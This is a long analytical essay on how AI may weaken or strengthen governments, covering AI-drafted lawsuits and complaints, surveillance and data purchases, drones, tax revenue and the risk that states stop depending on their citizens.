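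In Vermont, delays at a federal agency led to a surge of lawsuits that AI helped people file. Pro se cases, in which people represent themselves, rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the federal immigration agency to decide their applications, some of which had been waiting for two years or more. Online groups shared instructions for drafting the papers with AI. One applicant used Microsoft's free chatbot and paid a freelance lawyer $150 to polish the result. The filings weren't spam, since the plaintiffs wanted decisions that the agency owed them.

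State courts handle over 90% of American cases, and the evidence from them is mostly about who uses AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a Stanford study of complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated it with filings from before ChatGPT and filings that cited invented cases, which a chatbot had almost certainly written. After calibration, more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026 showed signs of AI. La Gaceta's *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA* reports that the share in that county rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 among people without lawyers, and reached 34% among lawyers.

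Heavy use of AI does not prove that it is adding cases. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, said in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that court administrators do not know whether it is. But she found it suggestive that contract cases are rising while injury and property cases are not, because she saw nothing in the economy to explain the difference. Her colleague Tashea evidently gives the economy more weight.

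### Complaints, records requests and public comments

Agencies also handle complaints, which in Britain seem to have changed mainly in length. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that a typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to around twenty. *AI clog* (2026), Media Drum World's summary of the Guardian report, adds that the subjects are still ordinary ones, such as missed bin collections, social care and objections to planning applications. Chatbots turn these complaints into legal claims, sometimes citing another country's law. Councils get no extra money when complaints increase.

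Evans was giving a practitioner's estimate, but Transport for London counts the requests it receives for official records. It received 4,769 in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak, so if these requests have become a much heavier burden, it is because each one takes longer to answer.

The backlog at Britain's employment tribunals shows little sign of levelling off. Individuals brought 14,000 new claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, while the tribunals closed fewer cases than before. By the end of June, 70,000 cases were open. The figures do not show how much of this is due to AI, and the job market could also have played a part. Researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the research organisation GovAI call the general problem "agentic flooding" (Kommersant's *The Guardian*, 2026).

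Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that applications by people without lawyers have risen sharply in Australia's Federal Court, and that a high proportion of the increase consists of appeals by people who had already lost in a lower court or tribunal. Dismissing a case quickly therefore does not always end the work, because the litigant may appeal.

Filings have not surged in every area. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of Social Security plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared, though Shah and Levy fear that AI-drafted suits over benefits will overwhelm federal agencies, which cannot easily expand their legal staff. Social Security plaintiffs must identify a legal error in an existing file, which is harder for a beginner than describing a grievance.

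AI can also make it harder for agencies to handle public comments on proposed regulations. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. Campaigns have sent form letters for decades, and agencies group the identical ones, but AI can make every letter different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments on an Idaho plan for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments on the plan.

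Still, agencies don't decide rules by counting comments. A thousand versions of one argument need only one answer, and software can group letters by argument as well as by wording. It would be much harder to handle as many different technical objections, because officials would need to work out which were serious. A company that wanted to delay a rule could now produce such objections cheaply, and a court might later side with the company if the agency had overlooked a good one.

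### Rules that no longer fit

An institution can also fail by asking the wrong question about a case, even with plenty of time for each one. Ball worries that the Food and Drug Administration does this by treating a condition such as Parkinson's as one disease in its trials when it may be many.

By a statistical rule of thumb, each group in a drug trial needs about 16 × (spread ÷ effect)² patients for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the drug's effect, where the spread is the standard deviation of the patients' scores. If symptom scores have a spread of 10 points and the drug improves them by 5, each group needs about 64 patients. But if only one patient in five has the form of the disease that the drug treats, the average improvement falls to 1 point, and each group needs about 1,600 patients. A smaller trial would probably miss a drug that works well for a fifth of patients.

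If doctors have a test that identifies the right patients beforehand, 64 per group is enough again. But a treatment designed for one person has no group of patients to be tested on. Neither extra staff nor AI that read applications faster would solve that problem.

Hammond predicts a more ordinary failure at the same agency, in which a surge of new drugs and devices gets stuck awaiting approval and patients turn to grey markets and to state laws that let them try unapproved treatments. More reviewers or better software would help clear that backlog, but if Ball is right, the agency needs a different standard of evidence. It has begun to look for one. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his own mutation, after the agency had cleared it in about a week. That November the agency's leaders proposed a general route for such treatments,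 under which it would still decide what doctors may sell or use, but based largely on evidence that a therapy corrects a known biological cause.

Courts have a milder version of the problem. Judges must read filings from people without lawyers charitably, and often overlook technical defects, because an untrained person may have a good case and express it badly. A chatbot can write a fluent brief that the litigant does not understand, and a charitable reading does little to help if that brief argues for the other side. Wendy Beetlestone, a federal chief judge in Pennsylvania, told Law360 that AI-written replies to a defendant's motion sometimes explain why she should dismiss the case.

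### Fees, forms, sanctions and faster judges

A much higher filing fee would keep more people out of court, but it would exclude them based on how much money they have rather than how weak their case is. Filing a federal lawsuit already costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, and that did not prevent the surge in filings. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so most of the additional plaintiffs apparently paid the fee.

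Making the loser pay targets weak claims better, since people with strong claims can expect to pay little. Australia's workplace tribunal, which seldom does this, ordered a former supermarket employee to pay 1,230 Australian dollars after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have known would fail. But the threat deters only people who can tell that their claim is weak, and a flattering chatbot makes that harder.

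Limits on length directly reduce the time courts and agencies spend reading. Some British ombudsmen now restrict the length of complaints or the number of attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. Standard forms also help, because the reader knows where to find the facts even if a chatbot filled in the form. In the Stanford study, debt-collection complaints, which creditors file on standard forms, showed almost no sign of AI. The Washington state judge told Law360 that she would rather have two or three pages on who the person is, what they want and why. Length limits and forms look like the easiest remedy available, and they don't require courts and agencies to rely on detecting AI, which the Stanford results suggest would be unwise.

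Sanctions have a narrower use. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that American courts had recorded more than $1.15 million in fines for AI errors. Penalties for similar errors ranged from a warning to suspension. A public database lists 574 American cases with such errors in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, though the increase may partly reflect judges looking harder. Sanctions also mostly punish invented citations. The same Washington judge described a filing that accurately cited real law that had nothing to do with the case, which no rule against fabrication would have stopped.

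Some offices don't answer automated messages. One British MP's staff, for example, no longer reply to automated letter-writing campaigns. Public bodies with a legal duty to respond have less freedom to do this. Britain's information regulator treats AI-drafted requests for records as valid, although it lets public bodies refuse some, such as repeated, nearly identical requests.

The remaining option is to close cases faster, but courts are far behind litigants in using AI. Only Congress can add federal judges, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990. According to Shah and Levy, interim guidance from the federal judiciary also bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy said judges might use AI for routine work while still making the decisions themselves. The Daily Journal reported that Los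 Angeles County's court has signed a pilot agreement with Learned Hand, a legal AI company. According to the Pulitzer Center, two of the court's judges told colleagues that the tool might later help with petitions from prisoners who say racial bias affected their conviction or sentence. Years in prison could depend on those petitions, so an error would matter far more than one in a parking appeal.

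Cohen-Sasson expects courts to keep adopting AI more slowly than litigants, because courts have to follow procurement rules, meet ethics standards and address concerns about reliability. British councils face fewer obstacles. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that some already use AI to summarise documents and draft emails.

AI can also help a government find work it no longer needs to do. Stanford RegLab (2025) built a system that searches a body of law for every provision of a given kind, and San Francisco's city attorney used it to list all the reports the city's laws require. Many of these requirements are burdensome and can serve little purpose after decades. After consulting the departments, the city attorney proposed an ordinance to delete or merge more than a third of the requirements.

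## Surveillance, security and the possibility of a stronger state

Governments can also use AI to watch people more closely and so enforce more of their rules. Hammond's argument therefore allows for a stronger state as well as a weaker one, and his thought experiment about X-ray glasses shows how a stronger one might come about.

Hammond writes that society could respond to such glasses in three ways. People could change their norms, in the extreme case by embracing nudism. They could defend themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the government could ban the glasses, inspect everybody's eyewear and punish violators. He doubts that people would agree not to use the glasses, because each person gains by using them whatever the others do, so everyone would end up with a pair even if they would all prefer a world without them.

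New norms would require no action from the state. Lead-lined walls would make it harder for anyone, including the police, to see people inside. A ban would need a larger and very intrusive state, since inspectors would have to search people to find something as small as a pair of glasses. Hammond prefers defence and suggests making it the easiest option by speeding up the development of defensive AI.

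### A few dangerous users

Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but he thinks a few people misusing it may lead to controls on everyone. He borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's "minority rule", in which a small group that cannot compromise sets the rule for all. For example, fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts.

Hammond's main example is airport security. After 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States tightened airport security and passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, and the public got used to both. Hammond considers the response an overreaction. He cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. The fear has faded, but the measures remain, and officials have used some of them against domestic threats.

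How far such controls spread depends partly on how many people can reach a target. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use some AI tool to hurt strangers. The chance that such a person is present is 0.05% in a café with 50 customers and about 39% in a stadium with 50,000 spectators, so searching people at the door makes more sense at the stadium. But if the tool works over the internet, all 3,400 such people in a country of 340 million can reach every target. Searches at the door are then useless, and the government would have to control the tool or watch what people do at home.

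Airports can search everyone because they control the building, and passengers who object can travel another way. Parks and small shops rely much more on people's goodwill. Hammond argues that if AI creates risks everywhere, more of these places may come to operate like "a surveillance state in miniature". He also describes a more pleasant airport, where a camera checks each traveller's face against a list of known threats and nobody has to take off their shoes. Travellers would save time, but they would find it harder to know what the camera had recorded or to challenge a mistake.

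### Full enforcement of laws written for lax enforcement

Bullock and colleagues explain how AI could make society more legible to the state. Police usually look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, whereas an AI model could watch every feed continuously. Governments could then enforce existing laws more strictly and monitor activities they now leave alone.

People can use the same technology to hide. AI could help them build opaque financial structures or invent synthetic identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". They point out that electronic payments have helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while Bitcoin has given money launderers new options. Anyone can read Bitcoin's record of transactions, but the record is of limited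 use to investigators who cannot tell who made a payment.

Even if the state wins this race, the result could be oppressive, because legislators write many laws on the assumption that most offenders will escape. Suppose the police catch one in a thousand drivers who roll through a stop sign, and the fine is $200. A rolling stop then costs a driver 20 cents on average. If cameras caught every rolling stop, someone who made two a day would owe $400 a day. Drivers would soon learn to stop completely, but legislators may never have expected people to obey the law that strictly.

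Full enforcement can be fairer than selective enforcement in one respect, since an officer who can choose to stop almost anyone may pick on people he dislikes. But automation brings its own bias when some people are easier to check than others. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the American tax agency, which audits recipients of a tax credit for low-paid workers at a high rate, partly because simple software can handle their returns. They hope more capable AI will be able to examine the complicated returns of the rich.

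Their main example of strict enforcement is Tesla's 2022 recall of cars that made rolling stops. They say that Tesla's driving software learned the habit from training on human driving, and that regulators then imposed a standard that would seem draconian for human drivers.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, Tesla engineers designed the rolling stop as a feature and released it in October 2020. If the driver enabled it, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour when it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was good, and no road at the intersection had a speed limit above 30. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, the company agreed to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars through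 a software update.

Bullock and colleagues' account fits later versions of the software better. InsideEVs reported that version 12 learned to drive from examples and kept almost none of the over 300,000 lines of hand-written code in version 11. In a demonstration of version 12, the car slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and a Tesla engineer said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely.

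Regulators also relied on a different law from the one that binds drivers. Most states require a full stop at stop signs, but federal law does not (Stumpf, 2022, *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*). The agency told Fierce Electronics that it relies on the Vehicle Safety Act, which covers defects that pose an unreasonable risk, including unsafe design choices. The feature's safety depended on the car's ability to spot a cyclist or read a speed limit, so regulators had reason to object even if a careful human could roll through the same junction safely.

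The recall still supports the broader point about state power. One company had written a rule for tens of thousands of cars and could change it remotely, so regulators did not need a camera at every junction. No traffic police force has that kind of control over human drivers. Hammond expects the same agency to lose its purpose when cars drive themselves, but here software made its job easier. Behaviour that the software had learned would be harder for the agency to spot, because no line of code describes it, but the agency could still test for it and demand an update.

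Bullock and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement in such cases could help by exposing bad laws and prompting legislators to fix them. Tesla's conditions could serve as a first draft of a more flexible stop-sign law. But people have to live under the strict version until legislators act.

### What the American government can buy

Hammond expects constitutional limits to push the most extreme monitoring into private hands. He also expects these limits, combined with companies' faster adoption of AI, to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society. Companies already do much of the monitoring, but this weakens the government only if it cannot obtain the data they collect.

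The most important limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant. From the 1970s, courts generally held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a third party, such as a bank. The Supreme Court narrowed that exception in 2018 for phone location records held by mobile networks, and again in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*.

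The case began with the robbery of a Virginia credit union in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they used a warrant to make Google hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The data led them to Okello Chatrie. Google recorded its users' locations about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor they were on. The government argued that getting this data was not a search, because it covered a short period and Chatrie had agreed to let Google collect it. The Court rejected both arguments and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

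The ruling covers data that the government compels a company to produce. Agencies can also buy data from brokers, which collect it from apps and other sources. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) reports that courts have not directly decided whether the Constitution restricts these purchases in the same way. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still bought location data. In Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), Don Bell, a lawyer at a watchdog group, compared these purchases to a police officer paying your landlord to let him into your apartment.

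Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the Court's reasoning should also cover purchases of location data, because people do not choose to share their movements with the police just by using a phone. They still expect the purchases to continue for some time, because agencies keep them secret, which makes them hard to challenge, and a court case can take years. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, argues that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because the data carry advertising identifiers rather than phone numbers. Laperruque and Ringrose reject this argument because an identifier can be traced to a person.

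Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, reports that in September 2026 the intelligence agencies published their first statistics on buying sensitive commercial data, while federal law enforcement remains less open about its purchases.

For now, private surveillance lets the American government get around the limits on its own surveillance, so Hammond's conclusion does not follow. That conclusion would become more plausible if Congress passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Laperruque and Ringrose favour as the faster way to stop these purchases. Companies could then know things about people that the police could learn only with a judge's approval.

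Companies can also limit surveillance by holding less data. Google now stores location history on users' own devices, so it has none to give police who bring a warrant for the data of everyone near a crime scene. Google was the main known recipient of these warrants, so this change may protect more people from them than the ruling does. Companies can also try to limit how the government uses their AI, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, though the threats that followed show that this can be risky.

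### Monitoring a million people

ICE is a good test of whether the government can use all this data, because it has a large budget and has published many of its plans. FedScoop's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* describes a $125 million agreement for a service that can continuously monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before they happen. The idea is older than the current AI boom, as ICE's parent department had a similar contract with another company from September 2020 to March 2025 and committed about $106 million to it.

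The range of data and the software available to analyse it have changed. According to Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sought vehicle location histories, advertising data, social media activity, financial information and communications records, and wanted contractors to build predictive models from them. It placed orders worth about $27.65 million in roughly the first two months of the agreement. Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* reports that ICE also has an AI platform with 12 applications in use and plans to add AI agents, though the documents do not show that all its databases feed into the platform.

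These records show what ICE is buying, but not how well it works. Predicting crime is difficult even with good software, because few people are planning crimes. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million are planning a fraud, and the system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 guilty people and 9,990 innocent ones, so about eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong. An agency might still find the flags valuable for deciding whom to investigate, but if it treated each one as evidence of guilt, it would mostly harm innocent people.

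In a case from Maine, an agent photographed people who were observing immigration arrests in January 2026, collected information about their vehicles and created records on eight of them. The government says he believed they might threaten officers. Two months later, border officers stopped one of the observers, Carlyn Williams, as she returned from Canada. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* reports that the government has acknowledged that the agent's entry led to the stop. None of this required advanced AI, since a person chose whom to record and a shared database made the record available to border officers. But AI could create such records automatically, for far more people.

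Safeguards have not kept up even with existing tools. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE gave new staff access to restricted information before they had passed background checks. The information was on an app that the data company Palantir built to help ICE find immigrants to arrest. The government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for the app.

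In China, the state does more of the monitoring itself. Hammond writes that its leaders studied the internet-aided revolts in Egypt and Tunisia and then invested heavily in online surveillance. By 2023, Chinese regulators had drafted rules that would require chatbot providers to verify their users and undergo security reviews. In July 2025, the government introduced a national online identity, officially voluntary, which people can use to sign in to websites and apps. This lets platforms collect less personal information, but the authorities can still match an account to a real person. The internet helped bring down weaker governments but gave the Chinese state closer control over its population, and Hammond thinks AI could give other strong states similar control.

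### Drones and territory

A state must also be able to stop violence within its borders. In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Sims (2026) argues that AI-guided drones make this much harder. He begins with two attacks in June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia. It had trained the drones to recognise the planes using photographs of one in a museum. Less than two weeks later, Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before a bombing campaign.

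Large countries have traditionally relied on distance to protect places far from the border. Napoleon's army wore itself out crossing Russia, but a truck carrying drones can drive into the interior. Sims predicts that small groups will use drones against power stations and water plants, and that fragile states, such as Yemen, will lose control of parts of their territory to warlords or to companies backed by a major power. He compares these companies to the Hudson's Bay Company, which governed large parts of North America for the British Empire.

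Sims expects stronger states to respond by monitoring their populations much more closely. They would scan communications and reading habits for signs of discontent, and register and track everyone within their borders. There would be fewer effective states, and those that remained would become more powerful and less free. He calls this a thought experiment and acknowledges that it may not happen at all.

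Both attacks are weak evidence for the claim about small groups, because states carried them out. The drones were cheap, but Israel also had extensive intelligence on its targets, and Ukraine had to get its trucks across a hostile country unnoticed. Few armed groups could do the same today, although AI may make the planning easier. Sims also acknowledges that the Ukrainian strike did not change the front line.

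Nobody has measured whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, raise the question and describe states and non-state groups racing to mass-produce drones and protect them. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) concludes from Ukraine that effective drone warfare needs advanced AI and close contact between combat units and a responsive industry, requirements that favour organised states. An armed group can buy drones, but it would struggle to redesign them every time its enemy found a way to jam them.

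Saboteurs, unlike armies, don't have to hold ground. Suppose a group builds 20 drones for $1,000 each, and a country has 5,000 substations and water plants that would each cost $100,000 to protect. The group spends $20,000, while guarding every site costs $500 million. A rich country could afford that, but it might find it cheaper to look for the group before it attacks, which means watching a lot of people. A poor country may not be able to afford either. This difference could produce the split that Sims predicts, with surveillance in strong states and disorder in weak ones, even if drones gave attackers no advantage on the battlefield.

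Drones could also strengthen a government against its own people. First Things' *The New Gunpowder* summarises the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that guns gave ordinary people power, because a barely trained peasant could kill a knight, and that drones will return power to whoever controls the machines. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes a Ukrainian assault in December 2024 in which robots and drones overran Russian positions with no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield. People still piloted the machines remotely. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that wars for survival between technological equals still require large numbers of people. A government putting down an unarmed protest would face no such equal, so it might need far fewer loyal soldiers than it does now.

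### When the state weakens and when it dominates

A state weakens if people can hide from it or attack it more easily than it can find and stop them. This is most likely where the government has little money, poor data and no industry able to supply it with AI. It could also happen in a rich country if agencies could not gather or buy the data they needed while private groups used AI freely.

Despotism becomes more likely when a government has the tools for it and nobody can refuse it. Government purchases of data make refusal harder, because no judge has to approve them and the people concerned seldom find out. Fully automated enforcement would remove another obstacle, because the government would no longer depend on thousands of officers being willing to carry out an unpopular law.

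Surveillance still meets resistance in the United States. In the November 2026 elections, several cities voted to remove networks of licence-plate cameras or to require public approval for new ones, and 80 civil rights groups asked the incoming Democratic Congress to restrict surveillance, Mother Jones reports. But the dispute doesn't split neatly along party lines. Jim Himes, the incoming Democratic head of the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew Section 702, a law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, before his party took control. A coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union opposed a rushed renewal, partly because AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

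Courts also restrain agencies, since someone an agency has wrongly flagged may need a judge to correct the mistake. The overload that Hammond treats as a stage in the state's decline could therefore leave the state's most coercive agencies less restrained.

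## Taxes and the state's dependence on its citizens

Hammond expects the American government to find it harder to pay for its police, courts and data contracts. In his scenario for 2032 to 2035, tax revenue falls for two reasons. Income shifts from labour (wages and salaries) to capital (profits, dividends and gains on investments), which the government generally taxes more lightly. AI accountants also complicate everybody's tax affairs, for example through convoluted partnerships, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, audits a much smaller share of returns.

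Partnerships can make tax avoidance hard to audit. They usually pay no income tax themselves but pass their profit to the partners, who report it on their own returns. A partner may be another partnership, so an auditor has to follow the money through every layer. Such a structure used to be worth the legal fees only for rich people, but AI could make it affordable for someone like a dentist.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

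If an economy has a total income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40, a government that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15% collects 18 from wages and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. If the workers' share falls to 30 and the capital owners' share rises to 70, it collects 9 from wages and 10.5 from capital, or 19.5 in total.

But Hammond also expects economic activity to take off in these years. If the economy grows by half and tax rates stay the same, revenue rises from 24 to 29.25, even though the government's share of national income falls from 24% to 19.5%. Growth of about 23% would be enough to keep revenue at 24. Without any growth, the government could get back to 24 by raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 21.4%.

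Owners of capital could undo the gain by using complicated tax arrangements to hide income. Capital income in the larger economy is 105, and if they hid a third of it, revenue would fall back to 24. So the shift towards capital makes the government poorer only if growth is weak or a lot of income escapes tax.

### How much federal revenue comes from wages

The US federal government collected $5,235 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Individual income taxes supplied 51% of this, payroll taxes 33%, and corporate income taxes less than 9%. Some of the 51% comes from dividends, capital gains and the profits of many small firms rather than wages. Withheld taxes, most of which employers take out of paychecks, are a better guide to how much revenue depends on wages. They made up $2,506 billion of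 the $3,655 billion collected in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, or 69%, according to the *Monthly Budget Review* (2026).

Corporate profits are a less dependable source of revenue. Corporate tax receipts fell 15% in fiscal 2025, partly because a new law let companies take larger deductions for certain investments. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, they were 30% lower than a year earlier. WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) reports that total revenue still reached a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026.

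Economists disagree about how US federal tax rates on capital compare with those on labour. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives top rates of 37% on wages, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026) argues that the top rates on labour and capital are both about 40%. One way to reach that figure for capital is to count both the corporate tax and the capital gains tax on the same profit. A company that earns $100 pays $21, and a shareholder who receives the other $79 as a gain pays $18.80, for a total of $39.80. But Axios notes that much capital sits in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which shelter it from tax. If AI profits go largely to such accounts and endowments, the government will collect much less than 40%.

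Labour's share of American income had reached a new low by June 2026, and S&P Global (2026) quotes an economist who sees AI as a leading cause of the decline since the pandemic. The newsletter writer econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, describes research by Zidar and Zwick that attributes about a third of the longer decline to relabelling. Many people who own the firms they work for, especially in professional services, finance and health care, now take as profit what they would once have taken as salary. This supports Hammond's point about partnerships, since people were changing the form of their income for tax reasons long before AI could help them.

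### Forecasts for federal revenue

*How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) models federal revenue if Congress leaves the tax rules unchanged. If AI drives rapid growth of 3.3% a year and labour's share of income falls, revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion, or about 3.3%, higher than it would otherwise be. If AI growth is slow, revenue hardly changes. The shift in income from labour to capital reduces the gain from growth but does not cancel it. Axios compares the gain with a $2.2 trillion deficit, of which $216 billion is only about a tenth.

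In a model by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, revenue does not fall unless labour's share drops from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and even then growth makes up the loss by the following year. ITIF calculates that the share has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year over the last 73 years. It also expects most displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. The calculation is reassuring about gradual change, but past averages are a poor test of Hammond's prediction of a break with the past.

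Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable if AI replaces workers. They simulate the loss of 10% of jobs and of all jobs, and vary whether displaced workers find new work and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. Pricing determines who gets the savings from replacing workers. If an AI company can charge nearly as much as those workers were paid, the savings become its profits, which the government can tax. If competition drives the price down to cost, customers get the savings as lower prices, and the federal government has no general sales tax to collect a share. Losing high-income jobs would be especially damaging to revenue because income tax rates rise with income.

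### Taxing spending, computers or AI itself

These forecasts are mostly about the current tax system, which Congress can change. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what should replace taxes on labour if AI can do nearly all valuable work. They divide the future into two stages.

In the first stage, people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, so Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption. If the people in the example above spend 80 of their 100, a 30% tax on spending raises 24, whether the money came from wages or dividends. The tax raises less if income moves to rich owners who save more of it. A constant tax on spending also falls partly on existing wealth, because owners pay it when they spend their savings. Unlike a continuing tax on the return to capital, it does not penalise people for saving.

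They would also tax rents, which are returns beyond what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. A company that would build a data centre for a 7% return but earns 30% has a large rent, and would still build if the government taxed some of it. But the government may struggle to tell a rent from a reward for taking a big risk.

Taxes on computing power work poorly in this stage because they discourage investment. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models produce, works better if it applies only to consumers, because it is then an ordinary tax on spending.

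In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, such as building more computers. Consumption taxes would miss these uses, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They treat the tax like a harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year. If AI capital returned 20% a year and people were less willing to put off consumption, the best rate would be about 11%.

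Taxes on AI already have political support. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, lists Bill Gates, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Simon Johnson among those who have proposed taxes on robots or computing. Cato objects that taxing capital reduces investment and eventually wages. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that there is too little to tax. One optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year, so even a 100% tax would not cover the deficit.

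Michel's comparison shows that an AI tax could not replace income taxes now, but if AI earned most of the country's income, there would be far more to tax. Cato's objection about wages also weakens if AI replaces workers instead of making them more productive. Cato also objects that capital can move abroad, which is a more lasting problem. Public ownership is one way around it. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) receives dividends wherever a company moves. Korinek and Lockwood also like such funds because they would pay most if AI took over much of the economy, just when revenue from wages was falling.

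### A state that can do without its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises almost the opposite worry from Hammond's, that a state run largely by AI could have higher tax revenue, less crime and more efficient services, and still stop serving its people.

Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence, as much as elections, gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. They credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations. A government funded by AI companies' profits would have less to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring voters.

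Automated enforcement and drones would also make rulers less dependent on loyal officers and soldiers. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that an autocrat with AI bureaucrats and armies might not need human supporters at all.

Elections might continue while citizens' influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues imagine this happening as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A government that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme version, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which elites undo public education and have no reason to support a basic income for the people AI has displaced.

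Trammell and Ho think this kind of argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. They compare this to how rich people pay taxes that support the legal system, which forces other rich people to pay. Such an arrangement could last indefinitely even if nobody needed the recipients' work.

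Pensions are only partial evidence for this. Today's workers have reason to support them because they expect to grow old and many have parents who would otherwise need their help. Neither reason would protect the payments if hardly anyone worked. Trammell and Ho acknowledge why people might want a stronger guarantee, and they rank the options by how much control over capital citizens get. A basic income gives citizens little control beyond their votes. Owning shares gives them dividends and a say in how companies behave. Under the option that gives them the most control, each citizen could have a switch that turns off some valuable machine, which would work rather like a strike.

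### The Gulf monarchies

Some states already rely largely on revenue that their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the standard examples rely on oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments like these can ignore their citizens more easily, because they don't need citizens' taxes and can use the other revenue to keep elites and the army loyal.

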